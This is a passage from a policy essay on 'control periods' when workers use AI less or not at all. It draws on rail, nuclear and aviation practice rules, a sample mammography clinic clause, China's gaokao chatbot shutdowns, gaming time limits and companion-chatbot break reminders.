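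But the simulated system failed often enough for researchers to calculate a detection rate every 10 minutes, whereas a good AI system might make one serious mistake in a week. If the takeovers worked by reminding people that malfunctions happen, they may not work with a system that rarely fails. A loan officer who spends 10 minutes on sound applications sees no errors, and could become more relaxed than before.

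Reviewing an agent's work also differs from watching an engine. A malfunction on a gauge is easy to recognise if you're looking at it, but a programmer can look straight at a faulty line of code and miss the fault because she is reading too quickly. It isn't known whether writing code by hand for a while would make her read more slowly. Her day also includes meetings, messages and lunch, which may already help her stay alert in some of the ways the takeover helped people who had been in a simulator for 40 minutes.

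Someone who supervises several agents isn't watching the others while she does one agent's work. The pilots who took over at busy times gained nothing from doing so, so the other agents would have to pause, or a colleague would have to watch them.

Testing whether taking over at intervals keeps people alert would be much cheaper than the year-long trial needed to test its effect on skill. Programmers could spend a day reviewing AI-written code with planted errors, randomly split into four equal groups. One group would review all day. The other three would stop for 10 minutes every hour, one to write code by hand, one to take a break, and one to look at errors that earlier reviewers had missed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught, the researchers would need about 390 planted errors per group, or 39 people who each met ten. They would need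 somewhat more in practice, because some people are better at spotting errors than others. If the programmers who took a break caught as many errors as those who wrote code, their employer could leave the AI on and give them breaks instead.

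## Rules that already set working time or practice for human operators

Some industries already set aside time for operators of automated equipment to work manually, or require them to have a minimum amount of recent practice. One British rail operator has an arrangement very close to a control period. American law sets minimum amounts of practice for reactor operators and airline pilots, but the best-known minimums are measured in shifts and landings and don't require anyone to switch the automation off.

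| Arrangement | Requirement | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Thameslink trains in London | Manual driving outside specified hours | Journeys with self-drive off |
| US reactor operators: shifts | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Time in a licensed job |
| US reactor operators: requalification | Listed events every one or two years, and an annual test | Exercises at the plant or on a simulator |
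| US airline pilots | Three takeoffs and three landings in 90 days | Takeoffs and landings, real or simulated |

### Manual hours on the Thameslink route

Thameslink trains cross London on north-south journeys such as Bedford to Brighton. For most of the way, the driver drives by hand and obeys signals beside the track. Between St Pancras and London Bridge, a digital signalling system can instead show a target speed on a screen in the cab. The driver can then press a button, and the train accelerates, brakes, stops at the next station and opens its doors by itself. The driver checks the platform, closes the doors and presses the button again.

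In notes to a press release from October 2023, Thameslink said that drivers select self-drive "at certain specified times". At other times they drive this stretch by hand, which lets them keep their official competency in manual driving with digital signals. This would be a control period, except that few people would call the self-drive system AI, because it follows a timetable and a database of the track.

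Drivers get plenty of practice at manual driving on the rest of the route, but they could lose the ability to drive manually with digital signals, because they would otherwise use those signals only with self-drive on. Clint Almeida, a driver who had just qualified on the system, said it "takes a lot of getting used to" not looking at signals beside the track. Similarly, if a bank's AI handled only personal loans and its officers decided business loans themselves, a control period would need to cover only the personal loans.

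The choice of hours probably reflects how many trains the line can carry. *Insights into the implementation of ATO on Thameslink* (Dorka and Thomas, 2022) gives modelled capacities for part of this stretch. The last column converts them into the average time between trains.

| Driving style | Trains an hour | Seconds between trains |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, very cautious | 21.8 | 165 |
| By hand, professional | 23.4 | 154 |
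| By hand, modified professional | 24 | 150 |
| Automatic, northbound | 28.4 | 127 |
| Automatic, southbound | 29.7 | 121 |

Planners wanted to run 24 trains an hour, with room for up to 30 to help the service recover from disruption. Modelling in 2008 indicated that manual driving could not consistently deliver even 24. Self-drive does better because it accelerates and brakes faster and more consistently than drivers do. At the busiest times, a few manually driven trains could therefore delay those behind them. When only 16 trains an hour are scheduled, manual driving is fast enough to avoid delaying passengers. Thameslink's release does not list the hours, but it states that other British lines due to get digital signals will not get self-drive, because only this busy section needs it.

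By October 2023, about 80,000 of the route's 100,000 digitally signalled journeys had used self-drive. Drivers did the other 20,000 by hand, the same share as an AI-free Friday. Not all of these were scheduled practice, since some probably took place during the trial phase that Dorka and Thomas describe, before general driver training began in May 2021. The figures still allow a rough estimate of how much capacity is saved by scheduling manual driving in quiet hours. Self-drive multiplies northbound capacity by about 1.21. If every hour were busy, driving a fifth of journeys by hand would reduce capacity by about 3.5%, by the earlier formula for lost output. In quiet hours the loss is close to zero.

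A bank with few applications on Wednesday mornings could save money in the same way. A programmer has no rush hour, so her employer would lose about the same output whichever day it chose. But practice in quiet hours doesn't get drivers used to driving by hand with another train two minutes behind them. If self-drive failed at half past eight in the morning, the operator might have to run fewer trains.

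Thameslink has shown that a working railway can fit hours of manual driving into its timetable. Its release doesn't give a minimum number of manual journeys for each driver or any results from tests of their manual driving, so it doesn't show whether drivers get enough practice.

### Manual driving on the London Underground

On some London Underground lines, manual driving is part of the job, so it needs no special hours. Connor (2023) explains in *London Underground Signalling*, a history of the signalling on these lines, that trains on the Central and Victoria lines drive themselves in normal service, but operators drive them by hand into and out of the sidings where trains turn round or wait. They use a mode called "coded manual", in which they follow a target speed shown in the cab while automatic protection stays on. Operators therefore get some practice with a safety system behind them,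 but short trips into empty sidings prepare them poorly for stopping a full train at a crowded platform.

London Underground also assesses its operators periodically. According to RAIB's *Report 01/2025* (2025), on the fatal accident at Stratford, an assessor in the cab may ask the operator to drive either automatically or by hand. Assessors may also sit among the passengers without telling the operator, to judge tasks such as door operation and announcements. At the time of the report, these assessments did not check whether operators of self-driving trains were paying full attention as their trains arrived at the end of the line.

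RAIB's inspectors watched 34 trains arrive at Stratford in January 2024 and saw two operators putting on coats, one putting on a backpack and another standing at the cab door, away from the controls. A month later, at Stratford and High Barnet, they saw nobody putting on a coat or bag. RAIB suggests that operators may have become more aware that investigators were interested in where they were looking. An employer that tests people only when they expect it may therefore learn what they are able to do without finding out how they normally work.

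After the accident, London Underground retrained all 3,500 of its train operators between November 2024 and December 2025. A coroner objected that no clear data showed the training had improved their concentration. Transport for London's *Inquest touching the death of Brian Mitchell* (2026), a letter replying to the coroner, accepts that the effect cannot be quantified in absolute terms because accidental falls onto the track are infrequent. The organisation instead reviewed a year of on-the-job assessments, which it took as evidence that operators were watching the platform and the track. It planned a more detailed audit by September 2026.

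A bank would have the same difficulty if its AI rarely made serious mistakes. But the bank could plant errors in its officers' work, whereas a railway can't easily stage a fall in front of a passenger train.

### Shifts at American nuclear reactors

*Operators' Licenses* (1987), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires an operator at a nuclear power station to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter, a total of 56 or 60 hours. This is about 11% of a full-time quarter of 520 hours (13 forty-hour weeks), or a little over four hours a week if spread evenly.

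The rule is otherwise different, because it counts time in the role and not time without automation. A shift counts only if the operator holds a crew position that requires a licence, carries out its duties and is responsible for them. A quiet night still counts, even if those duties are mostly monitoring automatic systems. An equivalent rule at the bank would require each loan officer to spend seven days a quarter at the loan desk, even if the AI decided every application while she watched.

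Such a rule keeps people familiar with the control room, the procedures and the current state of the plant, which should help with the out-of-the-loop problem. But a full-time operator meets the minimum in less than two weeks, so the rule mainly affects licence holders who spend most of their time on other work, such as training or management. It does much less for operators who are in the control room every day but rarely touch the controls, and they are the ones most like workers who use AI all week.

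Counting shifts by calendar quarter also allows long gaps. An operator could work five 12-hour shifts in the first days of January and the next five in the last days of June. She would meet the minimum in both quarters despite spending more than five months away from the job.

An operator who falls short must complete at least 40 hours of supervised shift work before she can resume. These hours must include a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts, and a representative of the plant's owner must certify that she has completed them. For reactors that don't generate power, such as research reactors, the minimum is 4 hours a quarter, and 6 supervised hours are enough to return. The minimum for power stations is at least 14 times as high. Anyone who applied the 11% figure to AI would have to explain why their work resembled a power station's rather than a research reactor's.

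The rules on requalification, the continuing training that every operator must complete, are closer to the idea behind control periods. They list 27 operations and faults. Operators must practise 12 of them every year and the other 15 every two years, except any that don't fit the plant's design. Some involve manual control, such as regulating the water supply during startup or changing the reactor's power by at least 10% with the control rods in manual. Another is a malfunction of an automatic system that affects reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction speeds up or slows down.

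Operators may do these exercises at the plant or on a simulator. A simulator is the only sensible option for many of the faults, such as a loss of coolant, which no plant would cause just for practice. Senior operators get credit for directing an exercise while someone else handles the controls. The regulator may also approve a different training programme if the plant has based it on a systematic analysis of the job.

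Every operator must pass an operating test each year and a written examination at least once per training cycle, which can last up to two years. Under the standard programme, anyone whose evaluation clearly shows the need goes into accelerated retraining. The nuclear industry therefore keeps its operators skilled by adding exercises for events that rarely occur on ordinary shifts, and then testing the operators. This is a better precedent for the performance standard that Gan and Gan favour than for a fixed number of hours without AI.

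### Three landings in 90 days

The American minimum for airline pilots is much lower when measured in time. *Pilot qualification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars a pilot from serving on an airline flight unless she has made at least three takeoffs and three landings in that type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days. The rule does not mention the autopilot or set a minimum time for flying by hand. A pilot who flew by hand for five minutes at each takeoff and landing could meet it with half an hour of manual flying every 90 days.

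The pilot rule avoids the long gaps that the nuclear rule allows, because it counts the 90 days before each flight instead of starting a new count each quarter. A bank that wanted its officers to decide 40 files a month unaided could do the same by counting the last 30 days. If it counted by calendar month, an officer could decide 40 files at the start of March and no more until the end of April.

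Under the airline rule, pilots can make all the required takeoffs and landings in an approved simulator. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, this has always been routine for relief pilots on international flights, and many domestic pilots did it too during the pandemic. Some pilots therefore stay qualified to carry passengers without having recently landed a real aircraft, so the rule does not support requiring live practice.

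To return to duty, a pilot who misses the minimum must make three takeoffs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot, an experienced colleague with authority to assess her. These must include a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument approach to the lowest limit that the airline is authorised to use. The check pilot must certify that she is proficient and may ask for more manoeuvres first. An employer could treat AI users who miss their practice in the same way, for example by giving a loan officer a set of difficult files with known answers.

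The rule for smaller operators, *Pilot qualifications* in the Code of Federal Regulations, is worded more strictly than the airline rule. It requires a captain carrying passengers to have made the takeoffs and landings "as the sole manipulator of the flight controls", a phrase the airline rule lacks. A landing that another pilot flew or helped to fly doesn't count. A rule for AI would need similar precision, since "decided by the loan officer" could otherwise include a decision that the system had already made for her.

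### Advice that nobody could check

Gan and Gan recount that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noticed an increase in errors when pilots flew by hand. In 2013 it encouraged airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights as well as training, because continuous use of automation does not reinforce the skill. Later that year, a working group from government and industry recommended that pilots get opportunities to practise manual flying.

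This advice comes closer to a control period than the rule on landings does, because it concerns what pilots do on working flights with the automation off. But airlines were free to ignore it. In 2016 the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation, who audits the FAA, found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use automation stayed proficient at flying by hand. The agency was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

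Three years after giving the advice, the FAA could not say whether pilots were following it. Finding out whether the advice had reduced errors would have been harder still. This failure is more serious because studies link recent practice to better manual flying, so the FAA needed to know how much practice pilots were getting. Thameslink, by contrast, could report how many journeys had used self-drive. An employer that recommended AI-free Fridays without recording who took part would likewise not know whether employees were following its advice.

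### Which conditions hold for people who use AI

A practice rule is easier to run for train drivers, reactor operators and airline pilots because they train for a defined job, need formal permission to do it, and have one employer organising their work. Their equipment or their employer's records can also show what they have done, and the failures they need to prepare for are known. Office workers and consumers who use AI meet these conditions to very different degrees.

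| Condition | Loan officer | Programmer | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal permission that depends on competence | Possible, through the bank's approval limits | Possible, through the right to approve code | No |
| One employer organises the work | Yes | Usually | No |
| A record of when the AI is on | For the bank's system | For the company's tools | Separate records at each provider |
| A known failure to prepare for | Outages and some kinds of fraud | Outages and some kinds of bug | Outages, which often matter little |

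A practice floor can be enforced when people need permission to do the work. A reactor operator who has done too few shifts can't resume her duties, and the regulations also provide for civil and criminal penalties. Her licence covers only the plant it names and ends when she leaves her employer. Many doctors who use AI also need a licence, so a medical regulator could add a practice floor to its existing rules. A loan officer may have no comparable licence, but the bank can decide who may approve loans alone and withdraw that authority from anyone out of practice. Nobody needs permission to write an email or plan a holiday, so there is none to withdraw from a consumer who skips practice.

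London Underground was able to retrain 3,500 people in about a year because it employed them all, chose their trains, controlled their shifts and already had a yearly training cycle. A large bank or hospital could do something similar. But a freelance programmer would have to organise and pay for her own practice, and her clients might not care whether she did. A consumer may use one company's chatbot on her phone and another's in her search engine, and neither company is responsible for how well she writes or reasons without a chatbot.

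Records are less reliable in an office than in a cab or cockpit. A train driver can't bring in a separate self-drive system, but a loan officer can photograph a file and ask the chatbot on her own phone. The bank's log would show that its system was off, but not whether she worked unaided. Office work is often easier to count, though, because each loan decision is a separate unit, whereas a pilot's manual flying is spread over parts of many flights. Programming is harder to count this way because one code change may take five minutes and the next a week.

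AI meets the last condition least well. The nuclear rules can list the faults that operators must practise because engineers know how a reactor is likely to fail. Engineers on the Central line know that automatic trains may struggle to brake on wet or leaf-covered rails above ground. Connor describes a program that predicts these conditions up to six hours ahead, so that the control centre can choose gentler braking. A language model's mistakes come with much less warning, because a wrong answer can look just like a right one. The bank can still prepare for an outage, since its officers would have to decide loans themselves, whatever the cause, but it can't list every mistake its system might make while running.

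These industries also guard against mistakes by the people who are practising. The signalling system stays on when a Thameslink driver takes over, a supervisor watches the reactor operator who has been away, and a check pilot watches the returning pilot. At the bank, a colleague could read a rusty officer's decisions before they reached the applicants. An employer that copied only the practice hours, without such a safeguard, would expose its customers to those mistakes.

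These precedents therefore apply best to jobs such as medicine and lending, where an employer controls the system and can restrict what an unpractised person does. They apply less well to programming and hardly at all to private life. They also support only some of the reasons for wanting control periods. Thameslink's manual hours and the American minimum practice requirements exist to keep people competent at their jobs, not to give drivers or pilots time without automation for their own benefit, so they are not a model for requiring AI-free time as a matter of autonomy.

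## How a control-period rule for AI could be written and enforced

A workable rule has to specify who must follow it, which functions the AI must stop performing and which it may continue, how to count the practice, and who picks the time. It also has to set out any exceptions and how a breach can be proved and punished. If a bank told its loan officers only "no AI on Wednesday mornings", an officer could follow the rule and still get little or no practice, by spending the morning in meetings or by deciding three easy files and leaving the rest for the system.

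### What the rule has to settle

The rule should apply to each person whose skill the organisation would need in an outage, not to the team as a whole. If the officers as a group had to decide a fifth of the bank's files unaided, one officer who disliked the system could decide that whole fifth herself, and her colleagues would get no practice.

A rule that defines the banned functions by their effect is safer than one that bans "AI", which invites arguments about whether a spreadsheet formula counts. The bank should switch off software that makes or recommends decisions, and also anything that ranks the files, because an officer who receives them in order of risk already knows roughly how the system scored them.

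Each unit for counting practice has its own loophole.

| Unit | Example | How someone could meet it with little practice |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Four hours a week without AI | Spend them on meetings and email |
| Shifts | One shift a week at the loan desk | Be present while colleagues decide the files |
| Number of cases | 40 files a month | Choose short or obvious files |
| Share of cases | One file in five | Handle few files overall |

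A requirement set as a share of cases adjusts to the workload, but at 20 percent, a part-time officer with 20 files a month would decide only four without AI. Working part-time doesn't slow the loss of her skills, so a minimum number of cases fits the skill argument better. For autonomy, hours are the natural unit, because people want the time itself.

Who should choose the time of the control period also depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim is autonomy, workers should choose it. If the aim is skill, choosing the time at random stops people from saving difficult files for the AI, although an employer might prefer quiet hours, as Thameslink probably did.

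A rule could limit the AI's role during a control period in three main ways. The AI could do nothing, which leaves the decision entirely to the person but lets her mistakes reach customers. It could warn her about serious errors, such as a forged payslip, but she might start to treat the absence of a warning as approval. Or it could review her decision afterwards. She would then have to form her own view first, though she might try less hard if she knew a check was coming.

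The rule should also limit exceptions. If any busy day counts as an emergency, managers will claim the exception on most days. The rule should therefore name the person who can cancel a control period and require the organisation to reschedule it. Assistive tools should stay on during control periods without anyone having to prove a disability.

Penalties should fall on whoever controls the schedule. Fining a loan officer does little good if her manager gave her too many files to finish without AI. A fine on the employer also has to be large enough to deter violations. If an AI-free Friday costs $231 of output per programmer, as in the earlier example with s at 1.3, a firm with 100 programmers would gain about $1.1 million a year by ignoring the rule. If inspectors caught one such firm in 20 each year, the fine would have to exceed $22 million to remove the incentive. Where people need permission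 to do the work, the threat of losing it may deter violations at much lower cost.

### A clause for a mammography clinic

Suppose that each radiologist at an imaginary clinic works five reading sessions a week and reads about 50 women's mammograms in each. An AI system marks suspicious areas and scores each woman's risk. The clinic wants its readers to judge one session in five before they see the AI's result, so it adopts this rule:

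1. The rule applies to everyone who reads screening mammograms for the clinic, including temporary staff.
2. In each block of five reading sessions, the scheduling software picks one at random for unaided reading. A part-time reader does at least one unaided session every two weeks.
3. The clinic assigns cases to unaided sessions in the same way as to other sessions.
4. The software hides the AI's marks and scores, and does not use them to select or order the cases, until the reader has recorded a decision and the location of anything suspicious.
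5. The AI's result then appears. The reader may change her decision, and the software keeps both versions. If she and the AI still disagree, a second reader decides.
6. The lead radiologist may cancel an unaided session if it would delay urgent care, but must record the reason and reschedule it within four weeks. Tools that enlarge images or read text aloud stay on.
7. Each reader takes a supervised test without AI once a year.
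8. A reader who misses her sessions, or fails the test and a retest, works alongside a second reader until she has caught up. A clinic that prevents readers from completing their sessions pays a fine.

This is looser than a control period, because the AI can still affect the final decision. The clinic accepts this because radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with AI. For a true control period, the clinic would have to drop the fifth point and leave the AI's result out of the decision.

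Random selection within blocks of five also limits the gaps between unaided sessions. A full-time reader would have at most eight aided sessions in a row, when her unaided session comes first in one block and last in the next.

The clinic needs a log to show that readers followed the rule. It could generate most of the entries automatically.

| Log entry | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Reader, date and how the software picked the session | Shows whether anyone chose an easy session |
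| When the reader opened the case, made her first decision and saw the AI's result | Shows whether her decision came first and how long she took |
| First and final decisions, with locations | Shows what she found before the AI helped |
| Cancelled sessions, with reasons and new dates | Shows whether exceptions have become routine |
| The woman's eventual diagnosis | Shows whether the first decision was right |

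The log cannot replace the test, because cancer is rare among women who attend screening. A full-time reader working 44 weeks a year would read about 2,200 women's mammograms unaided. At the rates in MASAI's control group, about 15 of those women would have cancer, and roughly seven in ten unaided sessions would contain no cancer. A reader who found 74% of cancers would catch 11 of the 15, and one whose rate had fallen to 60% would catch 9. That difference could easily be due to chance.

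A test can include many more cancers. The clinic could give each reader 150 old cases with known outcomes, 50 with cancer and 100 without, and require her to find at least 34 of the cancers and raise no more than 10 false alarms. The test would take about three sessions, or 1.4% of her year.

Some readers will get the wrong result even on this test. On the cancer cases alone, a reader who can find 74% of cancers would fail about one time in eight by chance. A reader who can find only 55% would pass about 4% of the time, but one who can find 65% would pass almost 40% of the time. The clinic therefore allows a retest before restricting anyone. The clinic would also need new cases each year so that readers could not memorise the answers.

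### Complying on paper only

A reader could avoid the effort by opening each case in an unaided session, clicking "normal", waiting for the AI's result and then correcting her decision. The log would contain a first decision for every woman, made before the AI's result appeared, so the reader would have met the requirement without reading anything.

A careful inspector could notice that this reader flagged no women on her first decision, when a conscientious reader would flag about 60 a year at MASAI's detection rate and the false-alarm rate that Danish screening had before AI. She could disguise this by flagging one or two women at random in each session and leaving each case open for a minute. But an inspector who checked the diagnoses would catch her within a year or so, because her first decisions would have missed nearly all of the 15 cancers.

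Other evasions would leave less of a trace. A reader could look at the AI's marks on the screen of a colleague at the next desk. The clinic could count sessions as unaided when its AI system was down anyway, which would give readers practice but no more than they would have had without the rule. A reader could also follow every instruction but pay little attention because she knew that the AI would check her work. The supervised test is the best protection against all of these because it checks whether readers can still find cancers, regardless of how they avoided the practice.

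### Three places to enforce a rule

A government could make the provider switch functions off, make the deployer keep records, or send an inspector to test people.

| Point of enforcement | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider switches functions off | That the provider's functions were off at certain hours | People can use another provider's tools |
| Deployer keeps records | Who worked without the deployer's AI, when and on which cases | The deployer may benefit from inaccurate records |
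| Inspector tests people | What people can do unaided | Doesn't show whether they had any time without AI |

The provider can turn a lending system off every Wednesday morning, but it doesn't know which officers are on duty or whether a bank is dealing with an emergency. The most useful thing it can do is give the bank controls for turning the system off. Bhatt and Sargeant would rather build limits on AI into the system than enforce them afterwards. The controls should also make it obvious whether the AI is on, as Herrmann wants for his timed interruptions.

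Deployers know who is working and on what, but a bank that loses output every Wednesday has a reason to overstate its compliance in its records. Someone has to check those records, and the 2016 audit found that such checks were missing in American aviation.

Testing is the only one of the three that measures skill directly, and it works whatever tools people have been using, but it does nothing to support autonomy. For a mammography clinic, the best arrangement is probably for the provider to build the hiding function, the clinic to keep the log, and an inspector to supervise the test and check a sample of log entries.

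### AI shutdowns during China's entrance exam

China has tried having providers switch off AI functions on a national scale. Its university entrance exam, the gaokao, largely determines who goes to university, and 12.9 million people registered for it in 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) reports that the country's most popular chatbots temporarily disabled functions including picture recognition during the 2025 exam. Otherwise, a candidate with a hidden phone could have photographed a question and received the answer.

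TechSpot described two designs that the companies used. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao stopped responding to pictures of test questions, while Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi disabled photo recognition completely. Blocking only test questions leaves other uses alone but depends on the AI to recognise a test question. Disabling photo recognition is harder to get around but affects more people. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reported that the restrictions had inadvertently affected some university students.

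The shutdown returned in 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026), the companies planned to block photo-based answers only during exam hours from 7 to 10 June and to keep answering questions about daily life. Homework apps for schoolchildren would also restrict their answers.

For *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑* ("AI Photo Answers Disabled During the Gaokao"), the reporters 伍 and 霍 (2026) tested whether AI services would answer a photographed exam paper during the gaokao. Outside an exam site in Shenzhen on the first morning, they sent Doubao a picture of a mock paper. On an iPhone, it replied that the function was closed and would return after each exam session. On a Huawei phone, it said only that the image was unacceptable and the upload had failed. Once the exam had started, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek refused the same picture. The test was small, but all four services blocked the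 paper. A control period should avoid unexplained errors like the one on the Huawei phone, because a worker who doesn't know that the AI is off on purpose may waste time trying to fix it.

The shutdown had advantages that a weekly control period would lack. It lasted a few days, everyone sat the exam on the same dates, and a handful of large companies ran the main chatbots. Nanyang Technological University's *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025) described the companies' action in 2025 as voluntary but widely interpreted as coordinated. The shutdown also affected people who were not taking the exam. SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a report that China had more than 515 million users of generative AI, about 40 for every person registered for the 2026 exam. The other users might tolerate losing one function for a few mornings and afternoons each June, but probably not every week.

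The exam authorities didn't rely on the providers alone, as they already banned phones from exam centres and used signal jammers. Global Times' *Multiple regions update gaokao security rules* (2026) reported that several provinces tightened their security checks in 2026 and looked especially for smart glasses. An industry source in 极目新闻's *2026年高考多地升级眼镜安检，智能眼镜到底有多强* (2026) warned that such glasses could help people cheat even without a network connection, in which case a chatbot company's shutdown would make no difference. The shutdowns show that providers can switch functions off at set hours, but there appear to be no published figures on whether this reduced cheating.

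### Limits on video games in China and South Korea

There is better evidence on the effects of China's limits on video games. From November 2019, game companies had to limit players under 18 to 1.5 hours a day, or 3 hours on public holidays, and block them between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government reduced this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

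*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from Unity Technologies, whose software many developers use to build games. The main dataset covered 7.04 billion hours of play by about 2.4 billion player profiles in China, over the 11 weeks before the 2019 limits and the 11 weeks after. Heavy play meant more than four hours a day on six days of the week. Zendle and colleagues later repeated the comparison for the 2021 limits.

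| | 11 weeks before | 11 weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| 2019: profiles playing heavily in a given week | 0.77% | 0.88% |
| 2019: average playtime per week | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours |
| 2021: profiles playing heavily in a given week | 0.44% | 0.59% |
| 2021: average playtime per week | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

Play became slightly heavier both times, but this doesn't mean the limits backfired. Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance that only a twofold or larger change in the odds of heavy play would matter in practice, and the 2019 increase was far smaller. Heavy play rose more over the same weeks in several other countries, including Belgium and Sweden.

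The study's main weakness is that its data did not include players' ages. The game company Tencent reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playtime on its games in China in September 2020. If their share in Unity's data was similar before the limits, halving their playtime would have reduced the total by about 3%, and the 7% rise in average playtime could have hidden that drop. Tencent's figure comes from after the 2019 limits, so minors' earlier share may have been larger. Zendle and colleagues still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their data are strong evidence that heavy gaming didn't fall overall in the games they studied, but much weaker evidence about how many minors obeyed the limits.

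Minors could get around the limits by borrowing an adult's account, using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be abroad, or moving to a smaller company's games. Unity's data included more than a million game identifiers, probably from tens of thousands of companies, many of them too small to check ages reliably. Zendle and colleagues could not tell which of these methods, if any, players used. They found no surge in new accounts, but children could have used their parents' existing accounts.

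The 2021 change may have closed another loophole. Each company monitored its own players, so a child who had used up a daily allowance in one company's game might have been able to continue in another's. An hour at a fixed time avoids this problem because every company can follow the same clock. A control period for AI has the same advantage over a weekly allowance of AI use, which someone could exceed by switching providers.

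South Korea's "Cinderella law", since repealed, used fixed hours from the beginning. From 2011 to 2021, it prohibited online game companies from serving anyone under 16 between midnight and early morning. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis of self-reported data suggesting that the restrictions had not reduced playtime, but they warn that people often misreport how much they play. The repeal doesn't show whether the law worked either, because a government can drop a law for reasons other than its results.

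### Personal accounts and models on one's own machine

Workers could get around a control period, for example by using a personal chatbot account. The company that runs the chatbot can't tell a loan officer on duty from a customer who wants to understand a loan, so it can't apply the bank's control period to the officer.

A model that runs on her own machine is even harder to control. She can use it without an internet connection, and no provider can switch it off or keep a record of what she asked. A law could require providers to build a timer into the models they release, but people who can edit the software could remove the timer.

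Employers can block chatbots and unapproved programs on work computers. Blocking them on personal phones would require far more surveillance, which would conflict with the aim of giving people more control over their working lives. Asking people to abstain isn't reliable, as Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies showed.

The size of this gap depends on the job. To cheat at the mammography clinic, a reader would have to copy patients' images out of the clinic's system, which would be risky and slow. A programmer could run a coding model on her own laptop and paste in the result, and the code might look no different from her own.

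If the rule is meant to preserve skill, a supervised test mostly makes up for the difficulty of detecting secret AI use. An officer who secretly used a chatbot every Wednesday would still have to decide the test files without it. Secret use matters less when the purpose is to protect autonomy, because a worker who freely chooses to use AI during her own AI-free time has not lost control to her employer. That kind of rule should restrict the employer rather than the worker. Workers could then enforce it through complaints, without anyone having to inspect their phones.

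### Break reminders for chatbots

Most existing time-based rules for AI services cover companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or emotional support. These rules require reminders, but the details vary from rule to rule.

| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | November 2025 | 15 July 2026 |
| Who receives the reminder | Users the company knows are minors | All users | All users |
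| How often | At least every 3 hours of continuing use | At least every 3 hours of continuing use | Every 2 hours of continuous use |
| Content | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | The chatbot is not human | Pay attention to the time spent |

California's reminder comes from Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB243* requires a "clear and conspicuous notification" by default. New York's companion law, as it took effect in 2025, requires a notice that the user isn't communicating with a human, which is not really a break reminder.

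The Chinese government issued its measures on 10 April 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links the two-hour reminder to users who show signs of dependence. But in a Japanese translation of the full text by the law firm City-Yuwa, the reminder is in a separate sentence that applies to anyone who uses the service continuously. Providers must also let people leave easily and may not prolong the conversation to stop them. Fines range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000), which is little for a large company, but the authorities can also order it to stop providing the service.

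A reminder is much weaker than a control period because the user can close it and carry on, without ever having to do anything without the AI. Under California's rule, a minor who talked to a chatbot for eight hours without a break would receive at least two reminders and could ignore all of them. The Chinese measures also exclude work assistants and educational services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so they wouldn't cover a bank's lending system or a programmer's coding tool.

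The Chinese rules for minors go further and require companion services to have a "minor mode" whose settings include limits on usage time. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. The measures do not set a number of hours, and their list of parental controls does not include blocking particular times of day.

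A time limit that shuts the chatbot off would be closer to a control period than a reminder is, but it would still be designed to reduce use rather than to give the child practice at anything. It would also work only if the provider could tell which users are minors. The measures require providers to take effective steps to identify minors, but a child could escape the limit by borrowing a parent's account, as young players could under the gaming rules.
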